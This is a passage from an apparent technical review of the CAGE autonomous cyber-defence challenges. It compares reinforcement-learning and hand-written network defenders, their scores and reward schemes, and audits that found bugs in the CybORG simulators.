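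Each specialist did badly against the attacker it had not trained on. The controller almost completely made up for this, doing about as well as one that knew the attacker's identity. The combination was a more general defence than either specialist, as Foley and Highnam describe it, only in that it covered two scripted attackers instead of one, because the evaluation included no active attacker that was new to both specialists.

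### CAGE 2: the network and the decoys

CAGE 2 became the standard test in the field, and by 2024 researchers had tried more than 30 methods on it. It kept the three attackers but greatly enlarged the set of defensive actions to 145, of which 104 place a decoy on a machine.

The first subnet contains five employee computers. The second contains three enterprise servers and the defender's machine, and the third contains three operational hosts and the operational server. Firewalls prevent the employee computers from connecting directly to the third subnet, so an attacker has to go through the enterprise servers.

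Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, worked out the exact routes from the documentation, the source code and their own experiments. Root access on an employee's computer reveals one particular enterprise server. That server is a dead end, but from it the attacker can search the rest of the subnet and find another one that leads to the operational server. By these rules, an unopposed attacker that makes no mistakes needs 15 steps:

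1. It searches the first subnet (step 1), then scans, exploits and gains root access on an employee's computer (steps 2 to 4).
2. It does the same three things to the enterprise server that this computer reveals (steps 5 to 7).
3. It searches the second subnet (step 8) and takes over the server that leads onward (steps 9 to 11).
4. It takes over the operational server (steps 12 to 14) and disrupts it (step 15).

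Once the attacker has exploited a machine, its next attempt to gain root access always succeeds unless the defender removes the attacker first. Decoys can stop the attacker earlier, because an exploit aimed at a fake service fails. Kiely and colleagues explain that the defender can set up a decoy in one step, while the attacker usually needs at least two to discover the deception. Decoys are an incomplete defence because the attacker may still pick a real service, and some exploits grant root access immediately. The Restore action also deletes any decoys on the machine, so the defender must set them up again.

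### One episode scored by hand

Kiely and colleagues give the reward at each step as

$$R = -0.1\,(h - 1) - s - r - 10\,d$$

where $h$ is the number of ordinary machines on which the attacker has root access and $s$ is the number of such servers. The 1 subtracted from $h$ is the attacker's permanent foothold. $r$ is 1 if the defender uses Restore and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server and 0 otherwise.

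In a hypothetical 30-step episode against B-line, the defender acts first in each step, as it does in CAGE 2. The attacker follows the route above, and none of its exploits fail. The defender misses the takeover of the employee's computer and reacts one step too late on the first enterprise server. It restores that server in step 8, then sets up decoys that occupy the attacker until the end.

| Steps | What happens | Reward per step | Subtotal |
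|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The attacker searches, scans and exploits | 0 | 0 |
| 4–6 | It has root access on the employee's computer | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 7 | It gains root access on the enterprise server | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| 8 | The defender restores the server | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| 9–30 | Decoys hold the attacker on the employee's computer | −0.1 | −2.2 |
| | | **Score** | **−4.7** |

If the defender had used Remove on the server at the start of step 7, before the attacker had root access, it would have worked and the score would have been −2.7. With no defence, and with the attacker disrupting the operational server in every step from the 15th onward, the score would have been −223.7, including 160 points lost to the disruptions. The contest's better entries averaged between −3 and −4 in this condition, so they were competing over a few compromised machines and Restores per episode.

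### The entries to CAGE 2

DST Group counted 20 novel submissions to CAGE 2. Kiely and colleagues count 18 and print scores for 17 of them. They sort the entries into four classes:

- Single-agent entries use one trained policy against every attacker.
- Hierarchical entries have several policies and a selector, as Mindrake's did.
- Ensembles pass each observation to several policies and take the most popular action. One entry was an ensemble of ensembles.
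- The last class covers everything without a deep neural network. Its only entry used tree search, which simulates possible sequences of future actions before choosing one.

Nearly all the learned defenders scored 0 against Sleep, so the other six conditions decided the ranking. The table gives the sum of each entry's average scores in those six conditions, using the midpoint of each published confidence interval as the average. Ranking the entries by this total produces the same order as in Kiely and colleagues' results.

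| Class | Entries with scores | Best total | Median total | Worst total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 6 | −54.6 | −57.4 | −119.7 |
| Ensemble | 5 | −56.9 | −68.9 | −145.7 |
| Single-agent | 6 | −70.1 | −84.7 | −137.8 |

The tree-search entry scored lowest. It was also so slow that the organisers could run only two episodes per condition, and they left it out of the published comparison.

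Kiely and colleagues conclude that the hierarchical approach was the most capable. Four of the top five entries were hierarchical, but the other two hierarchical entries came 11th and 14th. The teams also differed in their training methods, what they let the defender observe and probably how much work they put in. The top six all used PPO, and the two entries known to use other algorithms came 15th and 17th. The contest could not separate the effects of these differences, so its results are only modest evidence that hierarchy itself helped. No entry was a purely hand-written defender, so the contest also could not show whether learning was necessary.

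CardiffUni won with a hierarchical PPO defender that had a hand-written component. Kiely and colleagues number the entries instead of naming the teams, but the scores of their first entry match those that Le and Stadler list for CardiffUni. The defender used fewer decoys than the second- and third-placed entries and relied more on inspecting machines and removing the attacker before it gained root access.

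CardiffUni won on its results against Meander, one of the two active attackers, where it had the highest score at every episode length. Over 100 steps it averaged −16.6, against −19.4 for the runner-up. Against B-line, the other active attacker, it averaged −13.8 over 100 steps. The entries in second to sixth place all did better than that, by margins outside the confidence intervals, and the runner-up, the ensemble of ensembles, had the best score, −11.4.

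Kiely and colleagues also found that CardiffUni's defender used a larger share of its actions to set up decoys in short episodes than in long ones. They suggest that the best strategy may change late in an episode. A simpler explanation is that a defender sets up most of its decoys early and they stay in place, so the share of actions used on decoys falls as the episode goes on.

### Recognising the script

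A hierarchical entry depends on its selector recognising the attacker, which turned out to be very easy. Members of Mindrake returned to the problem for CAGE 2, and *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) plots the first four moves of each attacker's script. In those moves, Meander scans at least two different machines and B-line does not. A one-line rule based on this difference identified the attacker correctly in all 1,000 test episodes, as did a small learned controller that keeps a separate estimate for each sequence of early observations it has encountered.

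Using a specialist against the wrong attacker would have lowered the score, especially with the B-line specialist. Over 100 steps, the best B-line specialist scored −12.95 against B-line but −269.64 against Meander, which is worse than the score for leaving B-line unopposed for 30 steps. The Meander specialist was more robust, scoring −17.71 against Meander and −24.91 against B-line.

The controller from CAGE 1 was much worse at recognising attackers. After four steps in CAGE 2, it identified B-line 77% of the time and Meander never. When it chose again at every step of a 100-step episode, it was right 30% of the time against B-line and 43% against Meander. Even so, it did fairly well once it had better specialists to choose from. The six average scores add up as follows:

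| Controller | Specialists | Total |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1 design | CAGE 1 design | −107.9 |
| CAGE 1 design | Improved | −63.4 |
| One-line rule | Improved | −57.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the specialists. The last total would have placed the defender fourth in the contest, close behind third. The old controller probably did fairly well because it could switch at every step to whichever specialist suited the situation, without identifying the attacker.

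The defender applies the one-line rule only once, on the fourth step, and keeps the chosen specialist for the rest of the episode. An attacker that scanned a single machine in its opening moves and then explored the network like Meander would therefore face the B-line specialist throughout, though neither scripted attacker does this. For entries that used this rule, a high score in CAGE 2 means that the defender could tell two known programs apart and respond well to each.

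The runner-up had no selector, but its behaviour was still fitted to the scripted attackers. It concentrated on one type of decoy against B-line, and used a wide range of decoys and more Restores against Meander. The contest also tested every entry on the network it had trained on, and only later experiments changed the layout.

Foley and colleagues also looked at which information the specialists used. Hiding the bits that encode the attacker's access to each machine lowered the Meander specialist's average score from around −18 to −781, while hiding the bits that record scans lowered it only to −45. The policy evidently depended on the simulator providing the attacker's access, which is much of what a real defender has to find out for itself.

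### How close the winner came to the best possible score

Contest scores did not show how much better a defender could do. Le and Stadler count about 10<sup>39</sup> possible states in CAGE 2, too many for anyone to calculate the best policy by going through them all. Two later projects used explicit models of the game to approach the question.

Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024), in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, built a causal model of CAGE-2 from its source code, with equations that specify which quantities affect which others. They proved that a best strategy exists in this model and that a defender cannot learn the effects of its actions just by watching the network. To learn them, it needs either the model or controlled experiments.

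Their defender, C-POMCP, makes a fresh calculation at every step instead of consulting a trained policy:

1. It keeps a large set of guesses about the hidden state of the network, and favours those that best explain the latest observation.
2. It builds a tree of possible future actions and observations. It prunes actions that the causal model shows to be pointless, such as inspecting a machine when too little time remains to use the result.
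3. It simulates many continuations from the guessed states and takes the action with the best average outcome.

Hammar and colleagues proved that this procedure converges on the best strategy as search time grows. With less than 15 seconds of search, it was as effective as earlier methods that need hours of training, and it used about a hundredth of the computing time of CardiffUni's PPO defender. Tree search had previously finished last in the contest. The proof applies only to the model, which simplifies CybORG, and does not establish how close 15 seconds of search comes to the optimum.

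Le and Stadler measured the gap in more detail with their method, BF-PPO, which gives PPO an estimate of the full network state instead of the raw observation. BF-PPO produces this estimate in much the same way as the first step of C-POMCP. The table compares its average scores with those of the contest's top two entries.

| Defender | B-line, 30 steps | B-line, 50 | B-line, 100 | Meander, 30 steps | Meander, 50 | Meander, 100 |
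|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CardiffUni | −3.41 | −6.41 | −13.76 | −5.64 | −8.69 | −16.60 |
| Runner-up | −3.48 | −5.85 | −11.40 | −6.47 | −10.34 | −19.38 |
| BF-PPO | −3.42 | −6.24 | −12.82 | −4.22 | −6.92 | −11.56 |

Against Meander over 100 steps, BF-PPO's total penalty was 30% lower than that of CardiffUni's winning policy. The winning policy was therefore well short of optimal against an attacker it had trained on. Against B-line, the difference between the two was small, and the contest's runner-up did better than BF-PPO over 100 steps. So BF-PPO was not optimal either, although Le and Stadler present it as a way of approximating the optimum.

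BF-PPO had an advantage in this comparison because Le and Stadler trained and tested a separate policy for each attacker, while the contest entries had to handle either one. Both BF-PPO and C-POMCP also run a simulator while they defend, to generate guesses about the network. In CAGE 2 that simulator can include the attacker's actual script, which defenders of a real network would not have. All these scores are specific to the CAGE 2 code, in which researchers later found bugs.

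### CAGE 3: eighteen drones

The third challenge replaced the office network with a swarm of 18 drones that relays messages for people on the ground, for example after a disaster. An attacker has planted malware in the drones' firmware, and nobody can remove it before takeoff. *Canaries and Whistles* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2023) describes the scenario and the defender that led the ranking.

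Each drone has its own defender, which sees its own drone well, its neighbours partly and the rest of the swarm hardly at all. The drones move at random, so the routes between them keep changing. At each step, the malware has a 5% chance of activating on a random drone and replacing its defender. It then follows one of six strategies, with about a 10% chance of switching after each turn. Two spread the infection to neighbours, and two flood the network with traffic. The other two block a neighbour's traffic or silently intercept messages.

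A defender can try to remove a partial infection from its own drone, which works 90% of the time. It can also try to retake another drone, with a 75% chance of success, or block and unblock a drone's traffic. Retaking a drone uses bandwidth that is also used for messages. Each defender can also broadcast 16 bits to its neighbours at every step.

The simulated users on the 18 drones send one message each per step, and the team of defenders loses a point whenever a message is blocked, intercepted, dropped or cannot be routed. If the malware takes over the whole swarm, the team also loses 18 points for each remaining step. The worst possible score over 500 steps is therefore −9,000. The organisers averaged scores over 1,000 episodes and ranked 12 approaches from eight teams.

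A score of zero is impossible because users sometimes address drones that are out of range. Hicks and colleagues found that the swarm scored −355 with no malware, and −8,292 with malware and no defence. The last column of the table places each defender on a scale between these two scores.

| Team of defenders | Average score | Share of avoidable loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: always clean your own drone | −7,397 | 11% |
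| PPO | −7,618 | 8% |
| PPO with 16-bit messages | −6,745 | 19% |
| PPO with revised observations | −6,884 | 18% |
| Canaries and Whistles (hand-written) | −1,578 | 85% |
| 7 hand-written and 11 learned defenders | −1,488 | 86% |

Standard PPO, after 25 million steps of training, did worse than the simple rule. Canaries and Whistles is a protocol that Hicks and colleagues wrote by hand for this scenario. Every healthy drone broadcasts its identity number, the "canary", at each step. When malware takes over a drone, it displaces the defender and the canary stops. Neighbouring drones detect this and broadcast the infected drone's number, the "whistle", which other drones pass on. Nearby defenders then usually block the infected drone, retake it and unblock it. When there is nothing to repair, a defender cleans its own drone as a precaution, which accounts for just over 80% of its actions.

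Part of the gap arose because the programs had different information. The hand-written protocol uses a record of which neighbours were broadcasting a moment ago. The standard observation covers only the present, so a PPO policy without memory could not have learned the same strategy however long it trained. Hicks and colleagues added the missing history and removed details such as the drones' coordinates. This raised the score by about 730 points, but left it more than 5,000 short of the protocol's. They also stopped penalising the learners for messaging drones out of range, expecting this to help, but the average score was slightly worse, at −6,884 compared with −6,771 under the original reward.

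Training alongside hand-written experts helped far more. Hicks and colleagues first placed one learning defender in a swarm with 17 hand-written ones, then gradually increased the number of learners to 14, beyond which performance fell. The best mixture had 11 learned defenders out of 18 and scored about 6% better than the hand-written protocol alone. Each team played 1,000 episodes, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the learned defenders worked alongside seven hand-written ones, and their observations included the results of the hand-written messaging protocol.

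Hicks and colleagues trained all the learners without a centralised critic, a component that evaluates each defender's actions using information from the whole team. Most of PPO's successes with multiple agents rely on one, so the experiments do not establish how well learned defenders could do in this scenario. The contest ranking is consistent with their results, though, as hand-written defenders from several teams scored well above every learned one.

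## Results of CAGE Challenge 4 and of defenders tested on it since

CAGE Challenge 4 kept the team of defenders from the drone scenario but returned to a more conventional computer network. TTCP released the simulator on 20 February 2024, spent five weeks fixing problems that participants found, and held the contest from 29 March to 10 May. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, 2025) presents the challenge as a test of whether several learning defenders can protect networks too large for one.

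### A divided network

In the scenario, the fictional country of Florin runs drone patrols from a military base, and its neighbour Guilder attacks the base's network. Two deployed networks, A and B, each have a restricted zone and an operational zone. The headquarters has a public-access zone, an admin zone and an office zone. The contractor that controls the drones has a separate network.

Each of the four deployed zones has its own defender, and a fifth defender covers all three headquarters zones. No defender covers the contractor's network, where the attacker starts on a random machine and always keeps a foothold. The attacker can also appear inside a defended zone when a simulated user opens a phishing email or connects to a compromised service.

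The simulator generates a new layout for every episode, with one to six servers and three to ten user machines in each zone, so the defended zones can contain 28 to 112 machines in total. Because the layout changes, defenders cannot memorise a fixed attack route as they could in CAGE 2.

Each defender sees only its own part of the network. TTCP's standard observation has 92 numbers for a defender with one zone and 210 for the headquarters defender. These numbers encode process and connection alerts for each machine, the mission phase, which connections are blocked, and which should be. The observation also includes an 8-bit message from each of the other four defenders, and entrants have to decide what these messages mean.

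Each time a user works or connects to a service, there is a 1% chance of a false alert. On a network of 70 machines whose users were active at every step, that would produce about 350 false alerts in a 500-step episode.

### Missions and penalties

The defenders start at zero and lose points mainly when users cannot do their jobs. The penalties depend on the zone and the mission phase. An episode begins with a planning phase, followed by mission A in the first deployed network and mission B in the second. Each cell in the table gives three penalties. The first is for a user's failed work on their own machine, the second is for a failed connection to a service, and the third is for a disruption by the attacker or a user's contact with a compromised service.

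| Zone | Planning | Mission A | Mission B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 |
| Contractor | 0 / 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Restricted A | 1 / 3 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 / 3 |
| Operational A | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Restricted B | 1 / 3 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 |
| Operational B | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 |

These values make the timing of a Restore important, because the action takes five steps and the machine's user cannot work in the meantime. Under the published rules, if the user tries to work at every step, restoring a machine in operational zone A loses the team 50 points during mission A but only 5 during the planning phase. A good defender would therefore clean each operational zone before its mission starts. The code also deducts one point for every Restore, a penalty missing from the published tables.

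The phases also change which zones should be able to communicate. During mission A, operational zone A should be cut off from every other zone, and restricted zone A should connect only to headquarters. The defenders can block and reopen these connections. Blocking operational zone A during its own mission carries no penalty for failed connections, so it is an easy way to keep out an attacker coming from another zone, but it doesn't stop one who arrives through a phishing email inside the zone.

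### Action times and the scripted attacker

Actions in CAGE 4 take different amounts of time, unlike those in CAGE 2. Restore takes five steps, Remove takes three, Analyse and setting up a decoy take two each, and blocking or allowing traffic takes one. Monitor runs automatically. A defender cannot cancel an action once it has started.

The attacker in the official evaluation is a script called FiniteStateRedAgent. It chooses at random one of the machines it knows about, then chooses an action with probabilities that depend on how far it has got with that machine and whether it has already searched the machine's subnet. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, an audit of the benchmark, set out the probabilities:

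| Attacker's progress on the machine | Subnet not yet searched | Subnet already searched |
|---|---|---|
| Knows it exists | Search subnet 50%, fast scan 25%, stealthy scan 25% | Fast scan 50%, stealthy scan 50% |
| Has scanned its services | Search subnet 25%, test for decoys 25%, exploit 50% | Test for decoys 25%, exploit 75% |
| Has user access | Search subnet 50%, gain root access 50% | Gain root access 100% |
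| Has root access | Search subnet 50%, disrupt 25%, degrade 25% | Disrupt 50%, degrade 50% |

A subnet search and a fast scan each take one step, a stealthy scan takes three, an exploit takes four, and the attacker's other actions take two each. To disrupt a machine it has just discovered, the attacker needs at least nine steps: one for a fast scan, four for the exploit, two to gain root access and two for the disruption. It usually takes longer because the script keeps switching between machines. The test for decoys misses half of them and mistakes a real service for a decoy 10% of the time.

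In CAGE 2, a defender could use Remove between the exploit and the attacker gaining root access. This is harder in CAGE 4, where Remove takes three steps and gaining root access takes two. If the defender waits until the exploit has succeeded and the attacker continues immediately, Remove will finish too late. Early warnings help, but the attacker uses the fast and stealthy scans equally often, and about half of its scans raise no alert.

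The probabilities do not depend on the mission phase, so the attacker is no more likely to target operational zone A during mission A than at any other time, even though a disruption there would then lower the defenders' score ten times as much. A human attacker who knew about the mission would probably concentrate on zone A during that phase.

### The leaderboard

TTCP averaged each entry's score over 100 episodes against this attacker. Entries had three hours to complete all 100 on a standard cloud machine, which left about 0.2 seconds per step for the simulator and all five defenders. The tree search that Hammar and colleagues used on CAGE 2 ran for up to 15 seconds per step, so it would have been far too slow.

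The final leaderboard has 14 entries. The winner scored −113.81 and the runner-up −118.46, but 100 episodes are too few to tell reliably which is better. KEEP, a defender from the company Cybermonic, came fifth with −193.68. A team that does nothing scores about −6,593, according to Rice and colleagues, so the winner avoided 98.3% of that loss and KEEP avoided 97.1%.

*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, written by KEEP's developers, describes KEEP as the highest-scoring non-heuristic policy. By that classification, the four entries above it relied on hand-written rules. "Heuristic" could mean a complete set of rules or a learned policy with some rules added, so the ranking does not show how much of the top four's behaviour was learned.

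The winner's lead was much smaller than in CAGE 3. The winner lost 59% as many points as KEEP, whereas the CAGE 3 defender in Canaries and Whistles lost less than a quarter as many as the best purely learned team in that paper's experiments.

CAGE 4 suits hand-written rules in some ways. The observation includes both the connections that should be blocked and those that are currently blocked, so a defender can follow the mission's communication policy with a one-line rule. Ordinary users never connect to decoys, so an alert from a decoy always indicates the attacker, and another simple rule can respond to it. A learning program has to discover both facts by trial and error.

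### KEEP: the network as a graph

KEEP and a later defender, H-MARL Expert, are the only CAGE 4 defenders whose code and trained policies are both public, so most later papers compare their own defenders with one or both. When Rice and colleagues reran them, the average scores were within three points of the published ones.

KEEP represents the network as a graph, in which machines and other objects are nodes and the connections between them are edges. Each node has a list of numbers describing it. A graph neural network then updates every node's list using those of its neighbours:

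$$\mathbf{H}^{(\ell+1)} = \sigma\left(\mathbf{D}^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{A}\,\mathbf{D}^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{H}^{(\ell)}\,\mathbf{W}^{(\ell)} + \mathbf{b}^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Each row of $\mathbf{H}^{(\ell)}$ describes one node after $\ell$ updates. $\mathbf{A}$ records the connections between nodes, including a connection from each node to itself, and $\mathbf{D}$ contains each node's number of connections. Training sets the weights $\mathbf{W}^{(\ell)}$ and $\mathbf{b}^{(\ell)}$, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function.

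For example, suppose a server has an alert, with a value of 1, and is connected to two workstations that have none. Counting the connections to themselves, the server has three connections and each workstation has two. Before the trained weights are applied, each workstation's new value is $1/\sqrt{2 \times 3}$, or about 0.41, so its description now reflects the server's alert. KEEP applies two such updates, which carry information across two connections. One version of KEEP also computes a summary of the whole network and adds it to every node's description.

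The same small network then scores every action on each machine. Each machine has four actions (Analyse, Remove, Restore and setting up a decoy), so a new machine adds four scores. For blocking or allowing traffic, KEEP combines the descriptions of the two zones involved. PPO trains all of this together.

KEEP uses the same weights for every node, so the order of the machines does not affect its decision, and it can accept a network of any size. A conventional policy has a separate set of weights for each position in its input, so it may have to learn the same response many times. KEEP's developers changed the network layout to test separately how well it performs on unfamiliar networks.

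*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) also applies a graph network and PPO to CAGE 4, but handles network size differently. Its defender, TERLA, compresses the graph into a fixed-length list and chooses from a small, fixed set of actions, so neither grows with the network.

### H-MARL: a rule that chooses among learned policies

Singh and colleagues published H-MARL, a hierarchical defender, after the contest. It uses separate sub-policies for investigation and recovery, so each has far fewer actions to choose from. In the headquarters, a recovery policy limited to Remove and Restore would have at most 96 options, two for each of 48 machines, instead of up to 242.

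The master policy, which selects a sub-policy, is learned in H-MARL Meta and is a hand-written rule in H-MARL Expert. The Expert version averaged −129.53 over 100 episodes, with a standard deviation of 44.60 and a standard error of about 4.5 points. Its average was 64 points better than KEEP's but 11 points behind that of the contest's runner-up.

The better of the two public defenders is a hybrid. Its developers decided when it should investigate a machine and when it should recover one, and reinforcement learning taught it which machine to choose. Comparing it with KEEP does not isolate the effect of this hybrid approach, because the two defenders also differ in their observations and neural network design.

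### ACDZero: search during training

*ACDZero* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a graph-based PPO defender like KEEP and adds tree search, but only during training. Its method follows MuZero, a program that mastered Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a model it had learned. ACDZero likewise learns to predict the consequences of its actions, so its search does not need access to the simulator's code.

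For each decision during training, it proceeds as follows:

1. A graph network converts the observations so far into a compact description of the situation. The graph includes machines, subnets, ports and files.
2. The search tries out 16 sequences of future actions. A learned model predicts the next situation and the reward after each action, and a value network estimates what would follow.
3. The search counts how often it chose each first action.
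4. Training pushes the policy towards those proportions, alongside the usual PPO updates.

At each point in the tree, the search picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c_1\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the action so far, $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the current policy gives it, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The constant $c_1$ starts at 1.25. The second term favours actions that the policy likes but the search has rarely tried.

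Suppose the search has tried Analyse 12 times, with an average result of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Restore 3 times, with an average of 0.4. The current policy gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. The formula gives 0.72 for Analyse and 0.88 for Restore, so the search tries Restore next. If the search ends there, the final counts are 12 and 4, and training pushes the policy towards probabilities of 75% for Analyse and 25% for Restore.

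Once trained, ACDZero uses only its policy, without searching, so it can respond as quickly as KEEP. It scored −150.03 over 100 episodes. Li and colleagues call this a 29.2% improvement on KEEP's −193.68, but they divided the difference by ACDZero's score; relative to KEEP's score, the penalty fell by 22.5%.

They also report what happened on the network:

| | PPO on the standard observation | KEEP | ACDZero |
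|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −597.28 | −193.68 | −150.03 |
| Machines free of the attacker | 21% | 74% | 82% |
| Machines without root-level compromise | 84% | 96% | 98% |
| Recovery actions that were needed | 14% | 61% | 71% |
| Average steps to recover a machine | 138.6 | 58.7 | 46.2 |
| Disruptions per episode | 9.51 | 2.45 | 1.28 |

The first column shows that a score in this contest is a poor measure of intrusions. The attacker held about four fifths of the machines, yet the PPO team avoided about 91% of the point losses that a team doing nothing would take. The penalties depend on users' work and on disruptions, and an attacker with only user access interferes little with that work and causes few disruptions.

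Li and colleagues then removed parts of ACDZero one at a time. The score was −175.23 without the step that trains the policy to imitate the search, −162.45 without random variation at the start of each search, and −158.91 with a fixed value of $c_1$. They report that removing the search altogether caused the largest loss, with a score of −193.68 and a standard deviation of 21.07. Both figures match those they give for KEEP to two decimal places, so this is probably the KEEP result again and not a separate experiment. If so, some other difference between the two programs could account for part of the gain.

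ACDZero reached its final level of performance after 30,000 training episodes, against 40,000 for KEEP, but each step took 2.5 times as much computation. By those figures, its better performance required nearly twice as much training computation overall, although Li and colleagues describe the total time as comparable.

### HC-MARL: a chain of command

*HC-MARL* (Qu, He and colleagues, 2026) extends hierarchy from one defender's choices to the organisation of the whole team. Its system, designed for wargames, resembles a military chain of command. In the three-level version, one commander directs three regional commanders, who direct seven defenders, one for each protected subnet. A two-level version leaves out the regional commanders.

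Orders consist of eight numbers that set priorities for different kinds of action. A defender's neural network gives a weight to each of 82 possible actions, and the program multiplies these weights by the priorities. The program then combines the result with hand-written security knowledge, such as the rule that a defender should use Remove or Restore at once when an attacker has gained privileges on a machine. Subordinates send reports upwards as lists of 76 numbers. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, merges the reports from any number of subordinates into a single list of 76 numbers.

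Qu and colleagues also changed the rewards used in training. For example, a defender gains 0.2 points for a successful analysis, decoy or removal, and 0.5 for being the first to spot something suspicious in its area. These bonuses give each defender feedback on its own actions, which the shared team penalty does not. Defenders trained with the bonuses used Analyse and decoys more often.

The three-level team scored −146.2, which Qu and colleagues report as an improvement of about 30% over their version of H-MARL Meta, which uses a learned master policy. Depending on how they calculated the percentage, that baseline must have scored between −190 and −210. H-MARL Expert, which uses a hand-written rule, had already scored higher than the three-level team, at −129.53.

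The evidence that the chain of command itself helped is weak. The new rewards alone had improved on the same baseline by about 30%, so the hierarchy may have added little. Each evaluation had only ten episodes, so the standard error would be about 14 points if scores varied as much as H-MARL Expert's. Qu and colleagues evaluated the team after each of 200 rounds of training and refer to the "average optimal reward", which suggests that they chose the best result. That would overstate the team's typical performance.

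The team also had easier conditions than the contest's entrants. Three defenders could act at the same time in the headquarters, where the contest allows only one, and their reports were far longer than the contest's 8-bit limit.

### Learned and hand-written parts

The contest encouraged entrants to add their own components and allowed them to submit a custom wrapper, the layer of code that turns the simulator's raw output into observations and the policy's choices into commands (TTCP, 2024). Entrants could therefore change what a defender saw and which actions it could choose without altering the simulation.

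One common addition handles actions that take several steps. A defender that has started a Restore cannot do anything else for the next four steps, but the standard observation does not include whether an action is still in progress. H-MARL's wrapper therefore masks every action except waiting while the defender is busy, so the policy cannot choose them. KEEP's code also checks whether the defender is busy and, if so, withholds the policy's choice.

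Another addition is memory, which makes up for the gym reporting each alert only once. KEEP's observations retain evidence from earlier steps, and ACDZero's graph network receives the history of observations. ACDZero's graph also includes the results of the Analyse action on files, which the standard observation leaves out.

The table lists the defenders by score, along with the main parts their developers supplied by hand. The scores come from different research groups, and the audits give reasons to compare them cautiously.

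| Defender | Learned | Hand-written | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the standard observation | The whole policy | Nothing beyond TTCP's own wrapper | −597 |
| KEEP | The choice of action and target | Graph construction, stored evidence, check for actions in progress | −194 |
| ACDZero | The same, plus the model used in the search | Graph construction | −150 |
| HC-MARL | Commanders' and defenders' policies | Security rules, extra rewards | −146 |
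| H-MARL Expert | The sub-policies | The choice of sub-policy, action mask | −130 |

Li and colleagues attribute the gap of about 400 points between PPO and KEEP to the graph, arguing that PPO memorised the order of the machines. But KEEP's wrapper also gave it stored evidence and stopped it from issuing commands while it was busy. A fair test of the graph would give both defenders the same memory and check.

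## Audits of the simulators and of published scores

A CAGE score depends on the defender, the simulator's code, and how researchers run the evaluation. Outside researchers have found problems with both the code and the evaluations. Some are bugs, and others are undocumented design choices.

### Bugs in CAGE 2

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute went through the code of CAGE 2 and released a repaired version. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, sort the most notable bugs into three groups:

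- Some actions did not work as intended. The simulator mistook the decoy for Vsftpd, a file-transfer program, for a decoy of the web server Apache. The defender could not remove another decoy, Femitter, once it was in place. Some exploits failed on machines that they should have worked on.
- The rewards were inconsistent. The defender is supposed to lose points for machines that the attacker takes over, but only certain exploits reliably triggered the penalty.
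- The defender saw less than it should have. On some machines, intrusions were much less likely to show up in its observations.

The project's developer guide, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *cyborg_plus_plus*, adds that the simulator always reported Remove as successful, even when the attacker was still on the machine.

A learning defender adapts to whatever the code does, so it has no reason to prevent an exploit that brings no penalty. Emerson and colleagues think the bugs probably influenced defenders' strategies, but they do not report rerunning the contest entries on the repaired code, so the effect on the 2022 ranking is unknown. All the entries faced the same bugs, which gave no team an obvious advantage. Conclusions about tactics are less secure. For example, the contest analysis compared how often the leading entries used decoys, but some of those decoys were not what their labels suggested.

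The guide also explains rules that are easy to misread. Both sides choose their actions from the state of the network before the step, and fixed priorities settle any clash. If the attacker tries to gain root access, the attempt succeeds against a Remove in the same step but fails against a Restore. Some descriptions of CAGE 2 have the defender move first, which would let Remove work. The 10-point penalty for disrupting the operational server recurs at every step until the defender restores the server, even if the attacker does nothing more.

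The repaired simulator came with MiniCAGE, a much simpler rewrite of the same scenario that can be used to train attackers as well as defenders. MiniCAGE leaves out most of the detail about files and processes, and sets up the strongest available decoy automatically, which reduces the defender's possible actions from 145 to 53. It was 15 to 950 times as fast as the original, depending on the size of the run.

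To check that MiniCAGE behaves like CAGE 2, Emerson and colleagues paired three simple defenders with the B-line and Meander attackers and ran each pair for 500 episodes in both simulators. The scores from the two simulators had a correlation of 1.00, but a high correlation is easy to get with only six pairs and one defender that does nothing. The average scores also agreed to within their standard errors, which is better evidence that the simulators match. The test did not include a learned defender, which would be the most likely to exploit small differences between them.

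### Dropped orders in CAGE 4

Rice and colleagues set out to measure how much a human supervisor could add to a learned defender in CAGE 4. They wrote software that records, at each step, what the simulator did and, depending on the experiment, the supervisor's orders or the attacker's true position. For the first month, they did not realise that many of their supervisor's orders never ran.

The cause is the way the simulator treats actions that take several steps. Suppose a defender starts to restore a workstation in step 1, which keeps it busy until the end of step 5:

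1. In step 2, the defender's policy or a supervisor orders it to restore a server. The simulator checks that this is a valid action. It is, so there is no error message.
2. The simulator then checks whether the defender is busy. Because it is, the simulator discards the order and does not save it for later.
3. The defender's raw observation reports "in progress", which refers to the workstation. The log shows that the defender slept during step 2, with no trace of the order.
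4. The simulator adds up the cost of every order it received, including those it discarded. The team loses a point for a Restore that never took place.

If the policy repeats the Restore order in steps 3, 4 and 5, the team loses five points for one rebuilt workstation. Rice and colleagues confirmed this by sending four Restores to a busy defender. The team lost a point for each, and none had any effect.

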